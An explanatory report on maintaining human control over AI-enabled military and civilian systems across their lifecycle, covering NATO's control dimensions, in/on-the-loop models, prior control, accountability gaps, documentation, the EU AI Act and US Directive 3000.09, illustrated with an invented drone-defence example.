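# Keeping humans in control of AI-enabled systems across the lifecycle

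## Human control and the life of an AI-enabled system

Human control of an AI-enabled system is the ability of people to make informed choices in time to influence what the system does, so that they bring about a desired effect or prevent an unwanted one. An AI-enabled system is one in which artificial intelligence performs some of the functions, and it includes the people who operate it. Examples are a car that steers itself while a driver watches and an air-defence battery that picks out targets for its crew. The system's lifecycle runs from the decision to have it until its retirement, and covers its rules, users and updates as well as its hardware and software.

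Most of the thinking on the subject comes from defence. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, adopts a distinction from earlier NATO work between "meaningful" control, which serves law and ethics, and "effective" control, which serves military performance. The two overlap, since shooting down a friendly aircraft, for example, is a failure of both.

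### Nominal and real control

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to the UN talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) based the case for human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

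If the second premise is right, having a person authorise the weapon's use does little by itself to ensure human control. If that person approves whatever appears on the screen, the weapon hits the same targets it would have hit with nobody there. This is nominal control, in which a human is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome. Bode (2026), in a statement to informal UN exchanges on military AI, described it as a situation in which humans only appear to exercise control. In her reading, the draft text that states are negotiating on autonomous weapons seems designed to prevent nominal control, although it does not say so explicitly.

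Boardman and McNeish describe how nominal control arises. An organisation may include a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or that person may end up as a "moral crumple zone". This is the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a failure they could barely influence, much as the front of a car takes the force of a collision.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) discuss a civilian example in *Meaningful human control*. A car can normally complete a whole trip unaided, and its maker advertises it on that basis. The driver must still stay alert throughout and take over whenever a visual message and a loud sound demand it, but the car does not monitor whether the driver is able to. The driver is nominally responsible for the whole journey. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that people's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and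 authority to control the system, and it is hard to see how this driver's responsibility could meet that standard.

An operator has real control over an AI-enabled system only if they would notice a mistake and could stop it. A log of approvals cannot show whether they had that control, and an operator who always agreed with the machine may still have had it, since the machine may always have been right.

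### An invented example: drones approaching a base

The following example uses invented numbers to make these ideas easier to apply in calculations. A military base has a system that detects and classifies approaching drones and proposes which to shoot down. Its radar and cameras pick up an object 3 kilometres away. A model then takes 10 seconds to classify the object as a hostile drone or as something harmless, such as a bird, a hobbyist's camera drone or one of the base's own aircraft. If the model labels the object hostile, a single operator sees a proposal on screen to shoot it down and approves or rejects it.

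The drones fly at 20 metres per second, and the interceptor has to launch before they come within 1 kilometre. They cover the 2,000 metres before that point in 100 seconds. Classification takes 10 seconds, which leaves the operator 90. The operator needs 15 seconds to check one proposal properly by looking at the picture, comparing the track with the list of friendly flights and deciding.

In an ordinary month 1,000 objects approach the base, and 50 of them are hostile drones. The model flags 48 of the drones and 38 of the 950 harmless objects, an error rate of 4 per cent in both groups. Even so, 38 of the 86 proposals that reach the operator are wrong, or 44 per cent. An operator who approves everything will shoot at all 38 harmless objects, as the machine would alone. One who checks carefully can stop most of those shots. If the screen shows only proposals, neither operator can do anything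 about the two hostile drones that the model missed.

### The working description and its six dimensions

NATO research task group HFM-330, which studied human control for about four years under the Human Factors and Medicine Panel, wrote a working description of it as a common basis for its research. Boardman and McNeish report that the group described humans as having control when they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, so that they can enable an effect they want or prevent one they don't want, whether immediate or future.

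An earlier version by Boardman and Butcher referred only to enabling "the best possible operational outcomes". The later wording adds prevention, which covers an operator who stops a wrong shot, and future effects, which cover the choices people make long before a system acts.

The description uses six dimensions that an earlier NATO exploratory team drew up. The table gives an example of each from the base.

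| Dimension | What it refers to | At the base |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action are open to the user | The operator can wait, warn the guards or pick a target that the model missed, as well as approve or reject |
| Ability to affect behaviour | Whether the user has the functions to change what the system does, in real time or by setting bounds in advance | "Reject" really does keep the interceptor on its launcher |
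| Time | Whether the user can take in information, decide and act before it is too late | Ninety seconds allow a proper check; five do not |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether the user's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice | The operator knows that a friendly patrol is flying its own drone tonight |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the user knows the state of the system and what its recommendations rest on | The operator knows that fog has blinded the cameras and that the label comes from radar alone |
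| Ability to predict | Whether the user can foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances | The operator expects false alarms when geese leave the lake at dawn |

Boardman and McNeish stress that each dimension is a matter of degree and that control changes over time. An operator may have control at noon, with one drone in the air and clear weather, and lose it at night without anyone altering the system. Strength in one dimension does not make up for weakness in another. An operator who knows everything about the geese cannot use that knowledge with only two seconds to decide, and having 90 seconds does not help an operator who cannot tell a hostile drone from a friendly one.

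The scheme's weak point is the word "sufficient". The dimensions describe what people need but not how much is enough, so each project has to settle that by writing measurable requirements for its own system. Critics make the same complaint about meaningful human control as a whole. Boardman and McNeish cite the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who considers the term too ambiguous to serve well in policy or law, and Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition of it.

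States disagree even about whether to use the word "control". The draft under negotiation at the UN, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the United States rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The NATO description has no legal force and does not settle this disagreement, but it is useful in practice because it names things that an engineer or a trainer can look for.

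### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of control during use usually describe where a person stands in relation to a control loop. With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until someone approves, which is how the base's system works. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the standard definition of a weapon with a human out of the loop as a robot that can select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction".

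Boardman and McNeish equate standing on the loop with supervisory control, in which a person watches a system in operation and can intervene. The main alternative in the literature is human–machine teaming, in which people and AI agents divide the functions between them as the task requires. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, compare the two approaches for systems built on foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets, have general capabilities and can produce different outputs from the same input. Boardman and McNeish report that Tsamados and Taddeo, in an earlier version of that review, found supervision to be the prominent approach and judged it inadequate for such complex interactions.

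Boardman and McNeish warn that the picture of the loop, though clear, oversimplifies. It shows at which point a person may step in, but not whether that person has the time or the knowledge to do it well. The operator at the base is in the loop whether they check each proposal or approve all 86 unread.

### When supervision is not feasible

Boardman and McNeish give several reasons why people sometimes cannot supervise a system. An enemy may jam the link between operator and system, or terrain or weather may break it. The required response may be too fast for a person, as in the close-in defence of a single point. There may be more systems than people available to watch them, or the systems may produce too much complex information for a person to process.

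Faster drones, or more of them, leave the operator at the base less time to check each one. At 20 metres per second, the attacker's drones take 100 seconds to cross the 2,000 metres. Classification takes 10 seconds, which leaves 90 for the operator, enough for six proper checks of 15 seconds each. At 50 metres per second, the drones cross in 40 seconds, and the operator has time for only two checks. If twelve drones arrive together at the original speed, the operator has 7.5 seconds for each. The operator must then check half of them and let the others through, or approve some without checking them. Control over those approved without a check is nominal, even though no one has changed the software or the rules.

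*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of automated stock trading, where bots made about three-quarters of all trades on US markets by 2018. People can no longer manage the speed and scale of this trading. On 6 May 2010, many bots, together with other factors, caused a sudden crash. Regulators responded by adding market rules rather than having more people watch the trades. The paper adds that air defence and nuclear forces have fought at machine speed since the 1960s, so the difficulty is older than present-day AI.

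### Prior control

The alternative to supervision is prior control, in which people set limits before the system acts. A commander can restrict where a system operates, for how long and against what, fix its response to particular events in advance, and define the conditions under which it must shut down or abort. At the base, such orders might allow the system to fire without approval only between midnight and four, to the north, at objects below a certain size, and for no more than six shots before a person must release it again. A commander who sets those limits carefully may well have more influence over the result than an operator with 7.5 seconds per drone.

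Boardman and McNeish hold that prior control can count as meaningful only if it takes account of the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that might arise. Whoever sets limits in advance therefore has to imagine surprises that a supervisor could respond to on the night. For example, a rescue team may send up a small drone north of the fence at two in the morning, and the limits above would let the system shoot it down.

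Prior control also spreads the work over more people. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, the final report of HFM-330, published in December 2025, sorts control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by whom (one person or several) and by whether it is direct or indirect. A designer who decides which objects the model can tell apart exercises indirect control years before the first alarm. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven allow for a designer's control in a condition they call tracing, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt. Under this condition, at least one relevant person who designs the system or interacts with it, who need not be the operator, must properly understand, in moral and technical terms, what it can do.

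### Measures across the lifecycle

If much of the control over a system lies with people who are absent when it acts, an organisation has to prepare for that control early and maintain it later. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) places the start of this work before development and its end at the review after use. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), HFM-330's final report offers 17 possible approaches and treats control as part of a whole arrangement of people and technology that needs continuous attention.

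Boardman and McNeish give a shorter list, which they leave open to additions. They offer it as a framework, report no trial of the measures, and say that specific methods still need significant work. With regulation and policy taken together, the measures are these:

- Through regulation and policy, states and armed forces set the norms for everyone else, such as whether a base may ever let its system fire without approval.
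- In the system requirements, the buyer specifies what people must be able to do, for instance reject a proposal until the moment of launch, so that the supplier has to build it.
- In designing the functions and the interface, engineers determine what operators can see, understand and change.
- Through test and evaluation, which includes legal and ethical review, assessors check the system both alone and in connection with others before anyone relies on it.
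- In selecting training data, developers match the examples to the context of use, because a model that has never met the local geese may take them for drones.
- In doctrine, operating procedures and rules of engagement, commanders lay down who may decide what, and who answers for the effects.
- Through training, everyone involved in deployment and use learns how the system behaves and where its limits lie.
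- After integration with other systems, engineers reassess the whole and monitor it for unwanted behaviour that no single part showed alone.
- In their organisational culture, leaders make it normal to report mistakes and losses of control, so that someone can correct them in time.

At the base, almost every number the operator faces comes from one of these measures. The 90 seconds depend on the sensor range the buyer asked for. Interface and training together determine whether a check takes 15 seconds or 40. The 38 false proposals result from the training data and from the testers' decision to accept that error rate. Procedure and culture determine whether the operator feels free to reject a proposal at three in the morning with a superior standing behind the chair.

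## Theory: models of the lifecycle and why it is a cycle

Lifecycle measures depend on each other. If a base changes its rules of engagement, for example, engineers may have to redesign the operator's screen and instructors may have to retrain the crew. A list does not show these dependencies, so officials, researchers and engineers have drawn models that arrange the measures by time, by the people responsible for them, or by both.

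### Four models

The "sunrise" diagram came out of the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018. The chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, showed delegates a slide of "touch points" at which people can influence a weapon. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delegations first discussed four: research and development, testing, deployment and command, and use. Some delegations wanted to add the political decisions before development and the assessment after use, and the group's final list of six includes both. The UK submitted papers in 2018 and 2020. Boardman and McNeish reproduce the 2020 version, in which an inner layer holds six stages of a weapon's life, a second layer gives examples of activities in each stage, and a third adds outside influences such as regulation and standards.

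The diagram is useful mainly because it shows how many people contribute to control. In the invented example of the base, they include the minister who approved the purchase, the developers who picked the training images and the officer who writes the night orders.

A grid by the researchers Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum sorts these people by the kind of influence they have. Its governance layer contains rules and the bodies that make them, its socio-technical layer contains users with their training and procedures, and its technical layer contains the machine. Each layer has a cell for the time before, during and after deployment. Boardman and McNeish, who consider this perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature, fill the cells with examples such as these:

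| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review of a new weapon | Legal and policy advice to commanders | Evaluation of whether the policy worked |
| Socio-technical | Function allocation, which decides what the machine does and what people do | Recording who is accountable for effects | Analysis of critical incidents |
| Technical | Review of the quality of training data | Rapid retesting when developers retrain the system | Use of collected data to train the next version |

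Empty cells in the grid are easy to spot, and a project with nothing in its right-hand column has no plan for learning from use. In her doctoral thesis at Delft, Verdiesen (2024) placed the main effect of autonomy in the middle of the grid, among the people and procedures around a weapon in use. If the weapon itself selects how to carry out its task, nobody can steer it continuously, so the usual military means of control no longer fit. She found two gaps in the existing mechanisms and, to narrow them, used a monitoring method called the Glass Box, which translates an abstract value into something observable and then checks the system against it. She also added a feedback step so that reviewing a system's use can change how people interpret the value next time.

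NATO's HFM-330 group built its lifecycle around military operations. Its stages are design and development; testing; training, rehearsal and mission planning; mission execution; and a debrief. Law, policy, doctrine and organisational culture influence every stage. The model separates preparation for a particular mission from the general preparation of the system, because a crew that knows the equipment well may not know the airspace it is about to defend. The debrief examines whether people are using the system as intended and whether it behaves as they expected. Boardman and McNeish consider these checks especially important just after a system enters service, after developers retrain its model, and when it moves to a new environment.

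*Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, June 2026) describes an engineering lifecycle that often appears in frameworks from the IEEE, a professional body that writes technical standards. Its stages are planning, design, development, deployment, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. The sunrise diagram and the HFM-330 lifecycle have no separate stage for maintenance or retirement, although both stages affect control. A technician who fits sharper cameras at the base changes the images that reach the classifier, perhaps without knowing that this matters. Someone also has to decide when to retire a system that its crews can no longer control.

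### Why the stages form a cycle

Boardman and McNeish call the development, assessment, deployment and revision of AI-enabled systems a continuous cycle rather than a linear sequence. They assert this more than they argue for it, but their account of the stages provides most of the premises an argument would need.

Use reveals things that nobody could have known earlier. Testers try the situations they think of. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* points out that no testing regime can predict every outcome, least of all against an opponent who adapts. The base's testers may have flown every drone on the market at the system and still not know that its operators stop looking at the camera picture after a month of night shifts.

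A system and its surroundings also change after it enters service. Developers may retrain the model, an army may send the equipment to a desert, a new crew may replace the one that took part in the trials, or a government may change its policy. The UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* counts such changes to a system, its context of use and its environment as part of the lifecycle.

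Any of these changes can invalidate an earlier finding. Suppose developers give the base a more accurate classifier that takes 40 seconds instead of 10. That cuts the operator's time from 90 seconds to 60, enough for four proper checks instead of six. A team that tests only the model's accuracy would see an improvement and miss that an earlier trial, in which the operator coped with six drones arriving together, no longer applies.

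If use reveals new facts and changes invalidate old findings, the people who can alter the design, the orders or the training need to hear about both. Control therefore depends on the system's users reporting back to them. Without those reports, each stage relies on earlier findings that may no longer hold.

This argument does not settle how often people must repeat the cycle. Delegates to the 2018 talks asked whether a self-learning weapon would need a new legal review every time it changed itself. Hardly anyone could field such a weapon if it did, but without new reviews the weapon could become very different from the one the lawyers examined. The GGE on LAWS wanted reviews of modifications that significantly change how a weapon is used, which leaves open what counts as significant. Knut Dörmann, then chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the group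 that one difficulty was deciding when a new or modified system needs a review.

The return from use to design and testing must also be fast enough. According to HFM-330, designers and testers may sometimes have to work in the field to respond to what users report. Boardman and McNeish list rapid reassessment of control during an operation as a problem that still needs research.

### Control as feedback

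Control engineering explains in general terms why the path back matters. A kitchen timer switches an oven off after 40 minutes, whatever has happened to the food. A thermostat measures the temperature and responds to the difference between the measured and desired temperatures. Engineers call the timer open-loop control and the thermostat closed-loop control, because the thermostat receives feedback about the effect of its actions.

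Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at MIT, applied this idea to whole organisations, most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that accidents can happen even when no part is broken, if nobody enforces the limits that keep the parts safe together. On her account, everyone who controls something, whether a pilot, a manager or a regulator, acts on a picture of its current state, which she calls a process model. Instructions pass down through the organisation and reports come back up. When the reports stop, the process model goes out of date, and even a diligent manager gives orders suited to the system as it used to be.

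The night orders at the base work like the timer. The commander sets limits at midnight and learns nothing more until four, so control is open-loop during those hours. If the crew report in the morning that the system shot at two herons, the commander can change the limits for the following night, closing the loop a night late.

Leveson also distinguishes the structure that controls a system's development from the one that controls its operation, and insists on communication between them. In defence, this communication often has to pass between an armed force and a private supplier. A crew may report every false alarm to its headquarters, but the reports will not improve the classifier if the contract gives the supplier no reason to read them.

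Feedback can also mislead when it covers only part of what happened. The base's log of proposals contains the 38 harmless objects the model wrongly flagged but not the two hostile drones it missed. A commander who relied on the log alone would conclude that the system never misses a drone, and might relax the other defences. Someone has to look for misses separately, for instance by comparing the log with the guards' sightings.

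Leveson's theory is about preventing losses, whereas the NATO description of control also covers achieving an effect that people want. To achieve that effect, a report that a system fails to fire when it should matters as much as a report of a wrong shot.

### A line or a cycle

Dorsey and three colleagues work in law, engineering, political theory and international relations. While preparing an event at the UN, they discovered that they did not all mean the same thing by "lifecycle". To engineers, they explain, the lifecycle is linear overall. Work within a phase may repeat, as when designers build, test and rebuild something, but the project then moves on to the next phase. Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists usually mean a recursive process in which technologies, institutions, laws and professional habits keep affecting each other.

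This conflicts with Boardman and McNeish less than it seems to. Equipment does move in one direction. The base buys its radar, wears it out and scraps it. But findings and permissions, such as a measured error rate, a legal opinion or a crew's qualification, have to be renewed as the radar ages. A one-way model can therefore describe the equipment while a cycle describes what people know and have decided about it.

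Still, describing the lifecycle as a line or a cycle has practical consequences. Managers who think of a line will tend to regard the question as settled once the system passes its acceptance test, while those who think of a cycle will treat the result as valid for a certain version, crew and place, and reassess when one of these changes. The choice also affects who stays involved. Dorsey and colleagues want operators to take part in planning and developers to help analyse incidents after deployment. A buyer who expects the developers' work to end at delivery is unlikely to have a contract that keeps them available.

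Dorsey and colleagues acknowledge that engineering already has ways to govern a system throughout its life, but they argue that human control, agency and responsibility do not yet receive the same attention, particularly at the start. Before anyone writes code, an organisation has chosen the system's objectives, set the acceptable risk and divided the work between people and machine. If it considers human control only afterwards, it has already made many of the choices that affect that control without noticing, and it may have skipped the question of whether to have the system at all.

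### Control in advance and at the moment of use

Feedback from a mission improves the next one but comes too late to correct the mission it came from. People who agree that the lifecycle is a cycle can therefore still disagree about whether decisions made in advance are themselves control or only prepare for control at the moment of use.

The philosopher Steven Umbrello argues for control through design. In Boardman and McNeish's summary, he considers it more stringent than control during use because it does not assume that an operator's ability to intervene is enough. The operator may not understand why the system behaves as it does. A designer can rule out a class of mistakes in advance, for instance by preventing the base's system from firing at anything that carries a friendly transponder.

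*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends this reasoning to commanders. It describes human control as a series of judgments by developers, commanders and operators, rather than one person's act at one moment. The limits a commander sets in advance count as a form of control and can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Commanders need not write code, but they must understand the risks of the particular system. Operators still guide the weapon, observe it and terminate an attack if necessary. According to Just Security, however, operators in some ways have the least control of anyone in the lifecycle, because they face machine speeds, long periods of monitoring and the temptation to trust the machine.

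Diplomatic practice gives this view some support. *Human Machine Interfaces* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies three widely accepted ways to limit autonomous weapons: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and interaction between people and machine during use. People can exercise the first two largely before the weapon acts.

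The campaign group Article 36 responded to the British paper of 2020 with its *Letter to the UK government*. The group accepted that interaction between people and machines matters throughout the lifecycle, but feared that the UK was giving disproportionate weight to research and development. It asked for more attention to specific decisions on the battlefield.

The law of armed conflict explains much of this concern. An attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of a particular attack, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A developer cannot do either years beforehand, because the facts do not exist yet. The ICRC holds that these duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that those people cannot pass the duties to a machine. In a May 2021 position paper, it warned of a loss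 of human control and judgment in the use of force and called for new binding rules.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three roles for people in controlling weapons. A "fail-safe actor" prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, an "accountability attractor" meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility, and a "moral agency enactor" ensures that no machine makes the decision over someone's life. Work earlier in the lifecycle can make these roles easier, but someone still has to fill them when a specific attack is being considered.

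To test whether an order given in advance amounts to control, they borrow a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander has control over an outcome if there is an order the commander can give that satisfies two conditions:

- If the commander gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

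Suppose the outcome is that the system shoots down a hostile drone and nothing else. The night orders may satisfy both conditions as long as only hostile drones fly north of the fence after midnight. Once a rescue team sends up its own drone, the situation is no longer similar in the relevant sense, and the same order can produce a different outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that a commander should be less confident in such an order as information about the battlefield becomes more uncertain.

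Two weapons illustrate the difference. The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering weapon, can fly over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, and attacks them without further approval. During that time a mobile radar may move next to a school. The second weapon is an anti-tank artillery shell that a delegation presented to the UN experts in 2018. A person chooses the target area, and each of the shell's two munitions then scans a circle 200 metres across. A munition that finds no target destroys itself. Nobody can recall the munitions after release, yet by then the weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

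The artillery case is a good counterexample to the claim that control in advance can never be sufficient. It does not justify the Harpy, because far more can change over a wide area in nine hours than at a single target while a munition falls. Whether someone could abort the attack seems to matter less than how much the situation can change between the last human decision and the effect.

Amoroso and Tamburrini build this into a scheme in which the required control depends on the weapon, the mission and the place. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

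1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within goals set at the start, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for purely defensive systems that fire only at objects. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the limits of space and time were so narrow that people could reliably trace each targeting decision to a human operator.

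The base normally works at level 3, which an agreed exception could cover because the base only defends itself against drones. The night orders are at level 5, and four hours would probably be too long in airspace that a rescue team might enter. The scheme's difficulty is political, because governments that dispute even the word "control" would have to agree on a list of exceptions.

Umbrello's argument shows that an operator alone is not enough, but not that designers and commanders can do without one. They can do without an operator only where the situation will hardly change before the weapon acts. Elsewhere, the best they can do is give someone the time and information to decide.

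### Who answers for a shared decision

A second problem with spreading control over many people is that each can blame the others after a wrong strike. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's account, a commander may say that nobody could have foreseen the machine's bizarre mistake. The programmers, manufacturer and weapons reviewers may say that they played only a small part, or that no one can test for every battlefield. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge, and perhaps none of these people had either. A state could still pay compensation, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept this as a substitute, because compensation repairs harm, whereas criminal law condemns and punishes individuals.

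Delegates to the 2018 talks held that distributing control across the touch points does not dilute responsibility, because people remain accountable at every one. This is reasonable as a principle, since one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. A commander can be fully responsible for sending a system into the wrong place, and testers for approving a faulty one. But the principle does not give an investigator a way to find out who decided what.

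The UK government more firmly denies that the lifecycle approach shifts a commander's accountability to developers. Once a system is in the field, its trained operators and commanders at every level are accountable for how it is used.

This keeps the chain of responsibility clear, but it can turn the operator into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame. Operators are in this position if they answer for a system but buyers and designers determine most of what it does.

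The British reply includes a condition that could prevent this. The specification for the developers must ensure that users can rely on the system in a way that supports their accountability. How fair it is to hold an operator accountable therefore depends on how good the specification is. If a proper check takes 15 seconds but an operator at the base has only 7.5 seconds for each of twelve drones, it would be unjust to blame the operator for shooting down the rescue team's aircraft. The people who chose the sensor range and the size of the crew would be more accountable than the operator.

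### Documentation as a link between stages

An investigator needs records to establish who should explain what. Dorsey and colleagues call documentation possibly one of the most important tools of governance, though many regard it as an administrative burden. They want organisations to start documenting in the planning phase and continue throughout the engineering lifecycle. The records should include intended uses, operational assumptions, test methods, known limits of performance, human reviews and lessons from deployment. An investigator can then trace a failure in the field back to a decision in design or procurement.

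Records also provide the path back from use to design, provided that people write down their assumptions in a form that later observations can contradict. At the base, the entries might look like this:

| Stage | Recorded assumption | Observation that reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Drones approach at up to 20 metres per second | A guard reports one at 50 |
| Testing | The model flags 4 per cent of harmless objects | In one month it flags 10 per cent |
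| Training of the crew | A proper check takes 15 seconds | In exercises it takes 25, so 90 seconds allow three full checks instead of six |
| Night orders | Nobody friendly flies north of the fence after midnight | A rescue team asks to fly there |

Documentation cannot close every gap in responsibility. A complete file may show that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew, and a criminal court will then still find nobody guilty. But the file makes it harder for the organisation to let the nearest operator take the blame, and it shows which assumption failed.

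Dorsey and colleagues also warn that a lifecycle model that names the stages without specifying real oversight can create the appearance of responsible governance while constraining nothing. The nine-cell grid can fail in this way, because a project team can put a weak measure in each cell and call the work complete. The documentation that Dorsey and colleagues propose as a remedy can fail too, because staff can fill in forms without thinking, much as an operator can approve 86 proposals without reading them.

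An entry in the records serves a practical purpose if someone is responsible for comparing it with events and has the authority to suspend the system when the two no longer match. An organisation can check whether this works by counting how often reports on the system in use have led it to change a design, an order or a training course. If no report has led to a change after several years, the reports are probably not reaching anyone who can act on them.

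## Laws, defence policies and doctrine: what the documents require

People need authority to suspend an AI-enabled system or refuse to field it, and that authority comes from documents. A law sets a duty, such as not attacking civilians. A ministry turns the duty into a policy that names who must approve a weapon and states what its developers must prove first. Project teams turn the policy into requirements that a supplier can build to and a tester can measure. Once the system is in service, commanders limit its use through doctrine, an armed force's official guidance on how it operates, and through rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force.

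The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, so the ministry's policy at the invented base is that a person must be able to check every shot. To implement this policy, the buyer requires that the operator have at least 15 seconds to check each proposal. The commander adds an order not to fire north of the fence while a rescue team is flying there. If the buyer leaves out the 15-second requirement, the supplier can fulfil the contract with a system that gives the operator only 7.5 seconds, and everyone involved can still show that they followed the document that applied to them.

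### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a civilian law with unusually detailed rules on human oversight. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants, assesses borrowers or works as a safety component in a medical device. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

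Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks continuously throughout the system's lifecycle. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and look for further risks in data from the system's use. The provider must try to remove or reduce a risk through design before relying on safeguards, instructions and training. Before sale, the provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds defined in advance.

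Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows that it is wrong;
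- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Most of NATO's six dimensions of control have a counterpart on this list, but time does not. An overseer with a working stop button and 7.5 seconds per decision could satisfy every item. A regulator who objected would have to argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed.

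The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Where lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they may lift it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider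 must use these findings in its risk management under Article 9, so the Act makes it a legal duty to feed experience from use back into design. An armed force has to arrange the same feedback in its contracts.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It will therefore be some time before anyone can judge from experience whether Article 14 preserves control.

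The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who makes it or what technology it uses. If the supplier of the base's classifier also sold it for a high-risk civilian use, the Act would cover that use. The Act justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. The detailed rules on human control of weapons therefore come mostly from defence ministries.

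### Directive 3000.09 in the United States

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It distinguishes autonomous weapon systems from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version by the Washington think tank CSIS, set out to correct the common but mistaken beliefs that the directive bans autonomous weapons and that it requires a person in the loop. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and that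 judgment over the use of force is not the same as manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides where, when and why to release an autonomous weapon can exercise judgment in this sense without approving each target.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Between the two approvals, designers must give trained operators an interface that they can readily understand, that shows the system's state and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an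 opponent who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask an operator before continuing.

The Department of Defense's summary also lists compliance with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement, and consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI.

Some systems are exempt from the senior review, so whether the base's system needs it depends on how the system is used. In its normal mode, an operator approves every shot, so the system is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the commander let it fire by itself while an operator watched and could override it, it would be autonomous. It would probably still be exempt, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at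 objects rather than people. The system would clearly need the two approvals only under the night orders, when nobody supervises it.

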